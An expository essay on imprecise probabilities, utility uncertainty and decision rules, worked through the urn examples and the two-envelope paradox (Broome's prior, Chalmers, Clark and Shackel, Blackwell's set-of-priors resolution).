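# Imprecise credences and decision rules for agents unsure of their own utility or reward

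## Credences, utilities and sets of probabilities

An agent has imprecise credences when no single probability distribution captures its beliefs, so a set of distributions represents them instead. Statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers use such sets when the evidence is too limited to support exact probabilities. Some philosophers similarly represent an agent's values with a set of utility functions when the agent is unsure what it wants, or when there is no exact fact about what it wants. The subject bears on an old puzzle about two sealed envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other, in which ordinary probabilistic reasoning appears to imply that one should swap whichever envelope one has picked. The same puzzle arises for an agent that does not know its own utility function, including a machine whose designers leave it unsure what it should optimize.

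### Credence and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities* starts with the example of a shuffled pack of cards without jokers. An agent who knows nothing else about the pack should have a credence of 6/52 that the top card is a red picture card. Standard Bayesian theory holds that a rational agent has a credence in every proposition it can entertain, even the proposition that it will snow in London on some distant New Year's Day. These credences must obey the laws of probability, so none is negative, a proposition that is certain gets 1, and when A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B.

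A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …). According to the orthodox theory, the agent should prefer the option with the highest expected utility.

Comparing expected utilities requires numbers that measure the distances between outcomes as well as their order. If one option yields utility 2 or 4 with equal chances, and another yields 0 or 5 with equal chances, their expected utilities are 3 and 2.5. If the numbers showed only the order of the outcomes, anyone could replace the 5 with a 10, which would raise the second option's expected utility to 5 and reverse the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to get numbers that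 also measure distances. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4. Multiplying the old numbers by 4 and adding 1 gives the new ones, and both sets describe the same preferences.

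Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, by °F = 1.8 × °C + 32. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 °C are 50, 68 and 86 °F. On either scale the step from the coldest to the hottest is twice the step from the coldest to the middle one, so ratios of differences survive the conversion. "Twice as hot" does not survive it, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. The LessWrong post *Terminology suggestion* recommends the phrase "degrees utility" over "utils" for this reason. (Physical temperature does have an absolute zero. A privileged zero-utility option would likewise give ratios from that zero a meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out, but preferences alone do not supply one.)

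Replacing a utility function u with v = a·u + b, where a is positive, also preserves the ranking of options by expected utility. Because the probabilities sum to 1, an option's expected v is a times its expected u, plus b. In this sense, preferences determine a utility function only up to a positive multiple and an added constant.

The freedom to rescale a utility function is harmless when there is only one function, but it causes a problem when there are two. Two travellers may share every preference about the three cities, including those involving the 3/4 lottery, while one would love Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Their preferences don't determine how many of one traveller's units equal one of the other's. The same problem arises when the two functions are candidates for what a single agent wants.

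### Sets of probabilities

Suppose an urn contains 100 marbles. Thirty are red and the other 70 are yellow or blue, in a proportion the agent does not know. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, models the agent's beliefs with a family of probability distributions. Red has probability 0.3 in all of them, while the probability of yellow ranges from 0 to 0.7 across the family and blue has the remainder.

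Isaac Levi, one of the philosophers who developed the approach, called such a family a credal set. Philosophers often picture it as a committee whose members each have exact credences. Mahtani explains that whatever holds for every member holds for the agent, so the agent has a credence of exactly 0.3 in red and no more than 0.7 in yellow. Where members disagree, as they do on whether yellow is more likely than red, the agent has no definite opinion.

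Now let a bet on yellow pay $1 if the agent draws a yellow marble and nothing otherwise, and let utility equal money for sums this small. A member that gives yellow a probability of y values the bet at y × 1 + (1 − y) × 0 = y dollars. As y runs from 0 to 0.7, so does the expected value. The bet's lower expectation, the smallest value that any member gives it, is 0, and its upper expectation is 70 cents. The same arithmetic covers other $1 bets on the urn:

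| The bet pays $1 on | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| yellow | 0 | 0.70 |
| blue | 0 | 0.70 |
| red or yellow | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| blue or yellow | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The lower and upper expectations resemble the prices at which a dealer buys and sells. Under every probability in the set, there is an expected gain from buying the yellow bet for less than its lower expectation, or from selling it for more than its upper expectation. At 35 cents, some probabilities in the set favor buying and others favor selling.

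In the last row of the table, yellow and blue each have a lower expectation of 0, but the bet on both together is worth exactly 70 cents, because every member that takes probability from one colour gives it to the other. A list of ranges, one per colour, would miss this. Halpern makes the point with two other urns. In one, at most 50 marbles are yellow and at most 50 are blue; in the other, yellow and blue marbles are equal in number. Every event has the same lower and upper probability in both cases. Yet a bet that wins $1 on blue and loses $1 on yellow is worth exactly 0 to every member when the numbers are equal, and anything from −50 to +50 cents when they need not be. (Halpern prints −1 and 1 for that range, which looks like a slip, since no member gives either colour more than 0.5.)

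The least controversial principle for choosing with a credal set is unanimity: the agent prefers option A to option B when A has the higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. Unanimity ranks some options that a comparison of their expected-utility ranges leaves unranked. For example, if A and B have expected utilities of 2 and 1 under one function and 4 and 3 under the only other, their ranges (2–4 and 1–3) overlap, but the agent prefers A because its expected utility is higher under both functions.

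### Indifference and incomparability

The members of the set often disagree about which option is better, and the agent then has no preference between the options. This differs from indifference, because adding a small bonus to one option would make an indifferent agent prefer it, but may still leave this agent without a preference.

The bet on red is worth 30 cents under every member of the set, so the agent is indifferent between it and a sure 30 cents, and adding one cent to either option would decide the choice. The bet on yellow is worth 60 cents under a member on which the urn holds 60 yellow marbles, and 10 cents under a member on which it holds 10. This bet and a sure 30 cents are therefore incomparable, and raising the sure sum to 31 cents does not change how either member ranks them. They remain incomparable until the sure sum passes 70 cents, when it is worth more than the bet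 under every member.

Unanimity is harder to accept when the choice is between betting on blue and betting on yellow. The evidence is symmetrical between the colours, and Halpern reports that people are indifferent between the two bets. But the blue bet has the higher expected utility under some members of the set and the yellow bet under others, so unanimity makes the bets incomparable, and adding a cent to the blue bet need not decide the choice. Someone who feels that the cent should decide it has a reason to want a decision rule that goes beyond unanimity.

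Orthodox theory rules out incomparability with the completeness axiom, which requires that, for any two options, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. Some economists hold that preference is just choice, and on that view the axiom holds automatically, because an agent facing two options must end up with one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) replies that indifference and incomparability can lead to different behaviour when one option is slightly improved. An indifferent agent will choose the improved option, while an agent who finds the options incomparable may not. A single choice would not distinguish the two agents, though a long enough series might. Richard Jeffrey proposed the weaker requirement that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without violating the other axioms. Credal sets meet this requirement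 naturally, since each member is one way of filling the gaps.

### The case for imprecision and the reply to it

The main argument for credal sets is that beliefs should be no more definite than the evidence for them. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* quotes defenders of this argument before arguing against them. The philosopher James Joyce regards imprecise credences as "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Levi thinks an exact number can be unwarranted and arbitrary given the available evidence. The statistician Peter Walley held that no amount of clever reasoning will uncover a uniquely reasonable course of action when there is little or no information.

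Suppose an agent has two coins. It knows that one is fair and has seen it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, but it knows nothing about the other. A single distribution that treats the sides symmetrically gives heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, even though the agent has no evidence about the second. A credal set gives heads exactly 0.5 for the fair coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the unknown one.

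Defenders of imprecise credences disagree about whether thin evidence requires them. Mahtani notes that some merely permit them. Joyce thinks they are required, so on his view an agent who settled on 0.35 for snow on a far-off date would be irrational. But he allows a credence of exactly 0.5 for the unknown coin if the agent also knows that it came from a bag in which every biased coin had a partner with the opposite bias.

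Halpern, following the philosopher Henry Kyburg, adds an argument from long runs. If an agent gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the unknown coin and treats the tosses as independent, it must be more than 99.9% sure that a million tosses will produce between 498,000 and 502,000 heads. An agent ignorant of the bias should not be so sure. But the argument depends heavily on independence, and an agent with precise credences can avoid this absurd result by spreading a single prior evenly over all possible biases. It still gives heads 1/2 on the next toss, but every total from 0 to a million is now equally likely, so its credence that the total will fall in that range is only about 0.4%.

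The general reply to the evidential argument is that a rational agent can always settle on one number, and anything important about the quality of its evidence will show up elsewhere in its beliefs. For example, seeing the fair coin land heads moves the agent's credence a lot if it has seen no earlier tosses, but barely moves it after a hundred. As for suspending judgment, the philosopher Jon Williamson would have the agent adopt the least committal distribution that fits what it knows, which for the urn means 0.35 each on yellow and blue. The more permissive tradition of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti lets the agent pick any coherent number.

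What counts as "least committal" can depend on how the agent describes the problem. Jacob Chandler's argument for this, reported in the Stanford entry on imprecise probabilities, uses a quantity and its reciprocal. Suppose the agent knows only that X lies between 1 and 2. An even spread over X gives a probability of 1/2 that X is below 1.5. An even spread over 1/X, which lies between 0.5 and 1, gives the same event a probability of 2/3. Climate modellers face similar choices, because the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls are inversely related and describe much the same thing. The set of all distributions over X avoids this dependence, since it is the same set under either description. But it is very uninformative, and an agent that starts with it will find it hard to learn anything.

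Another way to reach a single number is to weight the members of the credal set and average them. Equal weights in the urn example give yellow a probability of 0.35. If the agent acts on the average, the disagreement among members no longer affects what it does, and the incomparability disappears. Williamson asks why an agent that distrusts exact probabilities should trust a set with exact boundaries, and why it should not go on to sets of sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its use requires. That seems fair as a point about modelling, though it implies that there is no very deep reason to stop at sets.

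Experiments also give imprecision some support. In a pattern that goes back to Daniel Ellsberg's work of 1961, many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on blue, but also prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single distribution makes both choices maximize expected utility, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Ranking bets by their lower expectations reproduces both choices (30 cents for red against 0 for blue, then 70 cents for "blue or yellow" against 30 for "red or yellow"). However, some experiments find the pattern less often than the textbooks imply, and Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suspect that people assume whoever offers the bet has rigged it. Even if everyone chose this way, that would not show that the choices are rational.

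The evidential argument shows that a precise credence often comes from something other than the evidence, but not that an agent who has one must go wrong. Elga's case for precise credences is based on how agents with imprecise credences fare over a sequence of bets.

### Facts, values and indeterminate values

In the urn example, the agent is uncertain about a fact, the number of yellow marbles, and could settle it by counting them. Utilities can be imprecise too. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich describes a graduate deciding whether to enter medical school who cannot assign an exact probability to succeeding there or an exact utility to life as a physician. Information would help her judge her chances, and experience would help her evaluate that life, but Weirich argues that reflection cannot make up for the lack of either.

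To cover such cases, a theorist can represent the agent with a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function, and apply unanimity to the pairs. The formal treatment is the same whether the agent is uncertain about its values or has indeterminate values, so the two are easy to confuse. Levi drew a parallel distinction for belief, between an agent that has an exact credence but cannot identify it by introspection and an agent that has no exact credence. He thought the second case was the interesting one. The philosopher Katie Steele has pointed out that Ellsberg's choices make sense only if the agent has no exact credence, because an agent with a hidden exact credence should use it to maximize expected utility, and no distribution in the set fits both choices.

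An agent that is uncertain about its own values has a utility function but does not know which function in a set of candidates it is. It can have credences about which candidate is correct and gather evidence, perhaps by trying the things it is unsure about. Weirich's example of someone who has never eaten passion fruit could be a case of this, if her taste for it is already settled and she only has to discover it. Weirich says only that no exact number represents her present attitude.

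An agent whose values are indeterminate has no true utility function to discover. Weirich mentions a choice between hiking along a mountain ridge and hearing Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, where even an ideally reflective person might neither prefer one nor value them equally. If her wants don't settle the comparison, no utility function in her set is the true one, and a credence of one half that a particular function is true would not correspond to any fact.

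## The two-envelope paradox with a single prior

A host puts some money in one envelope and twice as much in another, then seals and shuffles them. A player picks one at random, and before she opens it the host offers to let her swap it for the other. Nothing she knows distinguishes the envelopes, so swapping should make no difference to her. As with the bets on the urn, let utility equal money. There is nevertheless a short argument for swapping:

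1. Let x be the amount in the player's envelope.
2. Because she chose at random, x is equally likely to be the smaller amount or the larger one.
3. If x is the smaller amount, the other envelope holds 2x.
4. If x is the larger amount, the other envelope holds x/2.
5. So the other envelope is worth ½ × 2x + ½ × x/2 = 5x/4 on average.
6. Since 5x/4 is more than x, she should swap.

After swapping, she could call her new amount y and conclude by the same steps that she should swap back, and so on forever. Gill (2021) stresses in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem* that the difficulty is to explain what is wrong with the argument for swapping, rather than to prove that swapping is pointless.

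### Two ways to read x

Suppose the envelopes hold $50 and $100. The player's amount, x, is either $50, with $100 in the other envelope, or $100, with $50 in the other. Each envelope is therefore worth $75 on average. Step 5 wrongly treats x as the same number in both cases when it adds the 2x of one to the x/2 of the other. If the smaller amount is m, swapping is equally likely to gain her m or lose her m.

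The formula in step 5 is sometimes correct. In *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula*, Schwitzgebel and Dever (2004) describe a player who can keep the contents of a single envelope or bet them on a fair coin that doubles or halves the money. The bet is worth 1.25x, because the coin flip is independent of the amount in the envelope. They conclude that a letter can stand for an unknown amount in the formula only if the amount has the same expected value in every case that the calculation distinguishes. (Within each case, the payoff must also be a linear function of the amount.) The two-envelope calculation fails the first condition, because the player's amount is on average twice as large when she holds the larger sum as when she holds the smaller.

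Breaking this rule can lead to a bad decision even where there is no paradox. In another of their examples, an envelope is equally likely to hold $1, $2, $3 or $4. The player can take a sure $3.50 or open the envelope, which pays double the contents if it holds $1 or $2 and the contents otherwise. Since the payment is equally likely to be doubled or not, she might value opening the envelope at ½ × 2x + ½ × x = 1.5x, or $3.75, because x averages $2.50. But the four possible payments are $2, $4, $3 and $4, which average $3.25, less than the sure $3.50.

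Statisticians usually read the switching argument differently. They take x to be one definite amount that the player might find in her envelope, say $8. On this reading, x has the same value throughout, and the mistake is in step 2. The other envelope holds $4 or $16, and the chances of each depend on the player's prior, meaning her credences about the two amounts before she opens anything. The chances are equal only if she thought the pair (4, 8) exactly as likely as the pair (8, 16). For the argument to work at $16 as well, (8, 16) must be as likely as (16, 32), and so on for infinitely many pairs. Their equal probabilities add up to infinity if each is positive and to zero if each is zero. The probabilities in a proper prior add up to 1, so no proper prior makes half and double equally likely at every x.

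Gill thinks it is futile to ask which of the two readings is right, because whoever makes the argument does not say which expectation they are calculating. One can say that the probabilities are right and the amounts wrong, or the reverse. People still argue about the diagnosis. The preprint *The Relentless Two-Envelope Conundrum* (2026) attributes the paradox to "spurious probabilities" of one half.

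### Ackermans's four versions

In *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, Ackermans (2025) sorts the arguments by what x stands for and finds three kinds of fault: making a formal mistake, failing to account for variation or uncertainty in a unit of measurement, and using an invalid decision rule.

| Version | What x is | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | the actual amount in the player's envelope | confuses an actual amount with an expected one |
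| Ratio | a unit that differs from one possibility to another | ignores the variation in the unit |
| Impoverished sample space | a fixed unit of unknown size | ignores uncertainty about the size, which matters to the choice |
| Infinite | any amount she might find, under a prior with an infinite mean | needs a doubtful decision rule (one of its five variants makes a formal mistake instead) |

The ratio version measures both envelopes in units of x, the amount in the player's envelope. The ratio of the other amount to x averages 1.25, but so does the ratio of x to the other amount, so an average ratio does not show which envelope has the higher average amount. If she instead measures each envelope as a fraction of the total, each is equally likely to hold one third or two thirds, so each averages one half. This comparison is sound because the total has the same expected value whether she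 holds the smaller amount or the larger. Using a unit like x can cause the same error when the unit measures utility instead of money.

The version with the impoverished sample space allows only two possibilities: the other envelope holds either double or half of x, the amount actually in the player's envelope. Ackermans accepts that the expected value in this model is 1.25x. The model leaves out the tendency for gains to come with a small x and losses with a large one. If the possible amounts run from $1 to $200, a player who holds $1 gains $1 by swapping, and a player who holds $200 loses $100. Simplifying a problem this way can be harmless, and a model that fixes the total in the two envelopes instead of x gives the right answer.

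### Why swapping unseen gains nothing

Suppose that the smaller amount, m, has a finite mean under the player's prior. Because she picked at random, her envelope holds m or 2m with equal chances, whatever m is, and so does the other. The expected amount in each envelope is therefore

½ × E(m) + ½ × 2E(m) = 1.5 × E(m).

Both expected amounts are finite, so she can subtract one from the other, and the expected gain from swapping is zero.

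She may still have good reason to swap once she has opened her envelope. Suppose that the smaller amount is equally likely to be $1, $2, $4 or $8:

| She finds | Chance | Average gain from swapping | Chance × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/8 | +$1.00 | +$0.125 |
| $2 | 1/4 | +$0.50 | +$0.125 |
| $4 | 1/4 | +$1.00 | +$0.25 |
| $8 | 1/4 | +$2.00 | +$0.50 |
| $16 | 1/8 | −$8.00 | −$1.00 |

If she holds $2, $4 or $8, the switching argument is correct, and the expected value of the other envelope is 5/4 of the amount in hers. But if she holds $16, she is certain to have the larger amount, and the expected loss from switching then cancels all the expected gains from switching at smaller amounts.

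This doesn't require an upper limit on the money. In *The Two-envelope Paradox* (2000), Clark and Shackel give an example in which the smaller amount is $1 with probability 1/2 and 2ⁿ dollars with probability (1/3)ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. An envelope then holds $3.75 on average. Swapping is favorable only at $1 and $2, which add 1/4 and 1/12 to the expected gain. The expected losses from $4 upwards, weighted by their probabilities, are 1/9 + 2/27 + 4/81 + …, which adds up to 1/3 and cancels the gains exactly.

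When the prior has a finite mean, a player's expected gain from swapping without looking is the average of her expected gains at each amount she might find. That average is zero, so the gains cannot all be positive, and she cannot conclude that she would want to swap whatever she found.

### Broome's prior

*The two-envelope paradox* (Broome, 1995) showed that some proper priors make swapping look better at every amount. In one of its examples, the smaller amount is 2ⁿ dollars with probability (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The host could generate this amount by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 until the first head, starting with one dollar and doubling it for each tail. The probabilities 1/3, 2/9, 4/27, … add up to 1, so the prior is proper.

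If the player finds $1, she must have the smaller amount, because no envelope holds 50 cents. The other envelope holds $2.

Suppose instead that she finds x = 2ⁿ dollars, with n at least 1. There are two ways this could have happened:

- The smaller amount is x/2 and she picked the larger one. The probability is ½ × (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ⁻¹.
- The smaller amount is x and she picked it. The probability is ½ × (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ.

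The second probability is two thirds of the first, so the odds are 3 to 2 that she holds the larger amount. The other envelope contains x/2 with probability 3/5 and 2x with probability 2/5, which makes it worth

3/5 × x/2 + 2/5 × 2x = 0.3x + 0.8x = 1.1x.

If she finds $8, for example, the other envelope holds $4 with probability 0.6 or $16 with probability 0.4, so its expected value is $8.80. She will probably lose by swapping, but her possible gain is twice her possible loss.

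The earlier diagnoses don't apply to this calculation, because x stands for a single amount and the probabilities come correctly from a proper prior. Yet swapping looks better at every amount, so the player seems not to need to look before deciding. She could reason the same way about the amount in the other envelope and conclude that keeping her own is better.

The finite-mean proof doesn't apply, because the mean of the smaller amount is

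1 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/9 + 4 × 4/27 + … = 1/3 + 4/9 + 16/27 + …

Each term is 4/3 of the one before, so the sum is infinite. Both envelopes have an infinite expected value, so the difference between their expected values is undefined.

Any prior that favors swapping at every amount must have an infinite mean, as Ackermans proves. By swapping at x, the player gains x if the smaller amount is x and loses x/2 if the smaller amount is x/2. She gains on average exactly when

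P(smaller amount is x) > ½ × P(smaller amount is x/2).

Suppose this holds at every x and the lowest possible amount, k, has probability c. Then 2k has a probability above c/2, 4k has one above c/4, and so on. Each of these infinitely many amounts adds more than k × c to the mean, so the mean is infinite. Under Broome's prior, each probability is two thirds of the one before, which is more than the required half. Broome concluded that nobody had yet solved the paradox satisfactorily.

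### Replies to the infinite version

Chalmers (1994) argued in an unpublished analysis, *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, that the infinite mean removes the contradiction. If both envelopes have infinite expected value, each can be worth 1.1 times the other, because 1.1 times infinity is still infinity. He later decided that this resolved the numerical problem but not the player's decision about whether to swap.

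Chalmers's later reply, *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* (2002), builds on the older St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays 2ⁿ dollars if this happens on toss n. Each possible payment adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 dollar to the expected value, so the game has infinite expected value though every payment is finite. Chalmers imagines two envelopes, each filled by a separate play of the game. Whatever finite sum the player finds in her envelope, the other still has infinite expected value, so she prefers it. But before she looks, there is clearly no reason to prefer either envelope. He concludes that an option can be better given every possible value of some unknown quantity without being better overall.

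This conclusion conflicts with the natural thought that if a player knows she would prefer the other envelope whatever she learned, she should prefer it now. Chalmers suggests that such reasoning may be safe when all the expected values are finite and the sums don't depend on the order of their terms, but he leaves open what the weakest sufficient restriction is. His reply also implies that a player with Broome's prior should behave strangely. She has no reason to pay for a swap before opening her envelope, but she knows that once she has opened it, she should be willing to pay almost a tenth of whatever she finds. Ackermans points out that anyone who accepts such priors must give up the principle that an option's value to her now should equal the value she expects it to have for her later.

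Clark and Shackel object that infinite expected values are not the main problem. They construct a prior under which the expected gain from swapping is positive whatever amount the player's envelope holds, and these gains, weighted by the probability of each amount, sum to 7/12 of a dollar. The amounts in the envelopes still have infinite means, but a player who only received or paid the difference from swapping would face the same puzzle.

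Their own solution concerns the order in which one adds the gains and losses. An infinite sum is the limit of its partial sums, the running totals after one term, two terms and so on. Suppose the player groups the outcomes by the amount in her own envelope and stops at $8. Her total includes the gain of $8 when she has $8 and the other envelope has $16, but not the equally likely loss when the envelopes are swapped. Wherever she stops, one gain is left without its matching loss. Under Broome's prior, the total up to 2ⁿ dollars is (1/6)(4/3)ⁿ, which grows without limit. Grouping by the other envelope's amount gives the same totals with a minus sign. Grouping by the total in both envelopes pairs each gain with its loss, so every partial sum is zero. Clark and Shackel argue that only this last grouping respects the symmetry of the set-up.

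Ackermans replies that the expected gain is undefined in these cases, so there is no correct way to calculate it. On his account, when the player averages the gains at each amount, the result is what she now expects her expected gain to be after she looks. He thinks this average gives her no reason to swap before she looks.

Another problem is that Clark and Shackel's advice depends on how the host fills the envelopes, even when this makes no difference to the probabilities of the outcomes. They contrast the original puzzle with a variant in which the host fills the first envelope and then puts half or double that amount in the second, with chances that depend on the first amount. They hold that swapping the first envelope for the second is always rational in this variant. But with the chances they specify, every ordered pair of amounts has the same probability as in the original puzzle.

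Clark and Shackel's position is harder to defend once the player opens the envelope. They say that it would be rational for her to ignore what she finds, and that paying a quarter of the expected gain for each swap would probably lose money over thousands of games. But a player who finds $8 faces an ordinary bet, with a 40% chance of gaining $8 and a 60% chance of losing $4. Its expected value is 80 cents, and calculating it doesn't require an infinite sum.

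Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that utility has an upper bound. Expected utilities are then finite, so the finite-mean proof applies. Suppose that the player's utility equals her money up to 2²⁰ dollars (about a million) and doesn't rise after that. With Broome's prior, she still gains on average by swapping whenever she finds less than 2²⁰ dollars. If she finds exactly 2²⁰, she can only lose, because doubling the money adds no utility, and her average loss is about 315,000. She has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding that amount, which is just enough for the loss to cancel the gains from swapping at all the smaller amounts.

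Gill thinks this reply is too easy. He argues that even if a distribution is cut off at a finite limit, its mean can depend so heavily on very rare outcomes that a million draws would hardly ever include one. The average of the draws would then be far below the mean, and the mean would be a poor guide to action. In the example above, a player could easily play a hundred times without seeing the loss that makes swapping pointless on average. If Gill is right, bounding utility removes the contradiction, but the player still needs some guide other than expected value. The bound also needs its own justification, since valuing each further dollar as much as the last is not obviously irrational.

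### Opening an envelope without knowing how the host filled it

In the original puzzle the host says nothing about how she chose the amounts. Suppose the player opens her envelope and finds $100. To decide by expected value, she must judge whether $100 was more than half as likely as $50 to be the smaller amount. A precise prior always answers this question, and the answer fixes the most she should pay to swap:

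| Credence that the other envelope holds $200 | Its expected value | Most she should pay to swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $125.00 | $25.00 |
| 2/5 | $110.00 | $10.00 |
| 1/3 | $100.00 | nothing |
| 1/4 | $87.50 | nothing; she should want $12.50 to swap |

Complete ignorance seems to favor the first row, but no proper prior expresses it exactly. Gill describes a player who knows only that the smaller amount is positive. She then knows nothing more about its double, so her prior should stay the same when she multiplies every amount by two or any other positive number. Only a density proportional to 1/x has this property, and it is improper because the area under it is infinite. She can approximate it with a proper prior by cutting off the density at a very low and a very high amount. Half and double are then equally likely at almost every amount she is likely to find, but she has to make up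 the cut-off points, and the upper one determines where the large loss from swapping occurs.

Chalmers showed in his unpublished analysis that if the smaller amount is spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, a player who finds about $100 should think the other envelope is twice as likely to hold about $200 as about $50. Suppose she finds between $99 and $101. The smaller amount is in that same range if she picked the smaller sum, but if she picked the larger, it must be between $49.50 and $50.50, a range half as wide and so half as likely.

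She also cannot easily be indifferent whatever she finds, because each possible value of the smaller amount would have to be exactly half as likely as the one before. One of Clark and Shackel's examples has this property, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for smaller amounts of $1, $2, $4 and so on. With this prior, she is indifferent at every amount except $1, where she should swap. But the prior has an infinite mean, and a one-cent bonus for swapping would make her swap at every higher amount too.

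If a player's prior over the amounts has a finite mean, there must be at least one amount at which she would refuse a free swap. Two players who know equally little could put their lowest such amounts at $200 and $20,000, and neither would have any evidence that the other was wrong.

Gill describes a method, due to Thomas Cover, that needs no prior over the amounts. The player draws a random number from a distribution that can produce a number in any interval, and swaps if it is higher than the amount she found. If the number falls between the two amounts in the envelopes, she always ends up with the larger one. Otherwise she has an even chance. Her overall chance is therefore above one half whatever the host did, and her expected gain is positive too. But the improvement may be tiny, and it depends on where she concentrates the random numbers. She has as little evidence for that choice as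 she had for a prior.

With a single prior, a player who finds $100 in her envelope must put an exact price on swapping, even though the host has told her nothing that would help her calculate it. *The Two-Envelope Paradox Resolved with Imprecise Probabilities* (2025) proposes using a set of priors instead.

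## The two-envelope paradox with a set of priors

Kevin Blackwell argues in *The Two-Envelope Paradox Resolved with Imprecise Probabilities* that the player should use the whole set of priors that fit her evidence instead of picking one. He claims that this makes her indifferent between the unopened envelopes, in line with common sense, and that it captures other features of the case that no precise credence function can.

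In *An IP Solution to the Two-Envelopes Problem*, Blackwell (2022) accepts the main point of the precise analyses about the infinite version, that a gain at every amount need not add up to an overall gain. But he thinks this leaves open what the agent should do once she has seen the money in her envelope.

### An example with three amounts

Suppose the host tells the player that the envelopes hold either $10 and $20 or $20 and $40, but doesn't say how she chose between the pairs. Let t be the probability that they hold $20 and $40. The player's evidence about the host rules out values of t below 0.2 or above 0.7 and doesn't favor any value in between, so her credal set has one member for each t from 0.2 to 0.7. Every member gives her an even chance of having picked the smaller sum.

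| Envelopes hold | She holds | Gain from swapping | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $20 | $10 | +$10 | (1 − t)/2 |
| $10 and $20 | $20 | −$10 | (1 − t)/2 |
| $20 and $40 | $20 | +$20 | t/2 |
| $20 and $40 | $40 | −$20 | t/2 |

Within each pair, the possible gain and loss from swapping cancel, whatever t is. Under every prior in the set, swapping therefore has an expected gain of zero before the agent opens her envelope. She is indifferent, and a one-cent bonus for swapping would make her swap.

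Now she opens it and finds $20. She had an even chance of finding $20 with either pair, so the discovery leaves each member's t unchanged. Her expected gain from swapping is

t × 20 − (1 − t) × 10 = 30t − 10,

which runs from −$4 at t = 0.2 to +$11 at t = 0.7. Swapping and keeping are now incomparable. The host would have to pay her more than $4 to swap before every member favored it, or charge her more than $11 before every member favored keeping. If she had found $10 or $40, the choice would have been clear, because she would have known which pair the host had used.

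A player with a precise credence has to decide whether t is above or below 1/3. At t = 0.3 she should keep her $20, and at t = 0.35 she should pay up to 50 cents to swap, though the host has told her nothing that favors one value over the other. The switching argument uses t = 1/2, which makes the other envelope worth $25, or 5/4 of what she holds.

The members agree about the unopened envelope because each one balances the gains at some amounts against the losses at others. The table gives the expected gain from swapping at each amount, multiplied by the chance of finding that amount:

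| t | At $10 | At $20 | At $40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +4.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 1/3 | +3.33 | 0 | −3.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +2.50 | +2.50 | −5.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +1.50 | +5.50 | −7.00 | 0 |

### Desirable gambles

Blackwell analyses the player's decisions with sets of desirable gambles. A gamble assigns a gain or loss in utility to each possible state of the world. De Cooman and Quaeghebeur (2009), in *Exchangeability and sets of desirable gambles*, call a gamble desirable to an agent if she would accept whatever gain or loss it assigns to the actual state. They credit the main ideas to Peter Williams, who built on Bruno de Finetti's theory of betting. De Finetti worked with bets that an agent would take on either side, whereas Williams considered bets that she would take on one side, which allows for bets where she wants neither side.

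A set of desirable gambles is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- Zero: the gamble that pays nothing in every state is not in the set.
- Partial gain: every gamble that might win and cannot lose is in the set.
- Scaling: if a gamble is in the set, so is any positive multiple of it.
- Combination: if two gambles are in the set, so is their sum.

Blackwell (2023), in *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles*, calls combination the "package principle" and gives reasons for the other conditions. The set excludes the zero gamble because "desirable" means "better than the status quo", and the zero gamble is the status quo. Scaling holds because doubling every payoff doubles the expected utility. Together the conditions protect the agent from a Dutch book, which is a package of bets that she would accept one by one although the whole package might lose and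 could never win. If such a package were desirable, its opposite would be desirable too by partial gain, because it might win and could never lose. Combination would then make their sum desirable, but their sum is the zero gamble, which the set excludes.

A credal set determines a coherent set of gambles. This set contains every gamble with a positive expected value under all members of the credal set, plus any others that partial gain and combination require. The agent prefers option A to option B when the gamble "A minus B" is in the set of gambles, so this rule restates the unanimity principle.

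With the four states in the order of the first table, swapping an unopened envelope is the gamble (+10, −10, +20, −20). Its expected value is zero under every prior in the set, so neither it nor its opposite is desirable. That would also be true if the priors disagreed about whether the swap was favorable, so the theory needs another way to recognize indifference. De Cooman and Quaeghebeur call a gamble weakly desirable if adding it to any desirable gamble gives another desirable gamble. The agent can then be called indifferent to a gamble if the gamble and its opposite are both weakly desirable. The swap meets this condition because adding it to another gamble doesn't change that gamble's expected value under any prior in the set.

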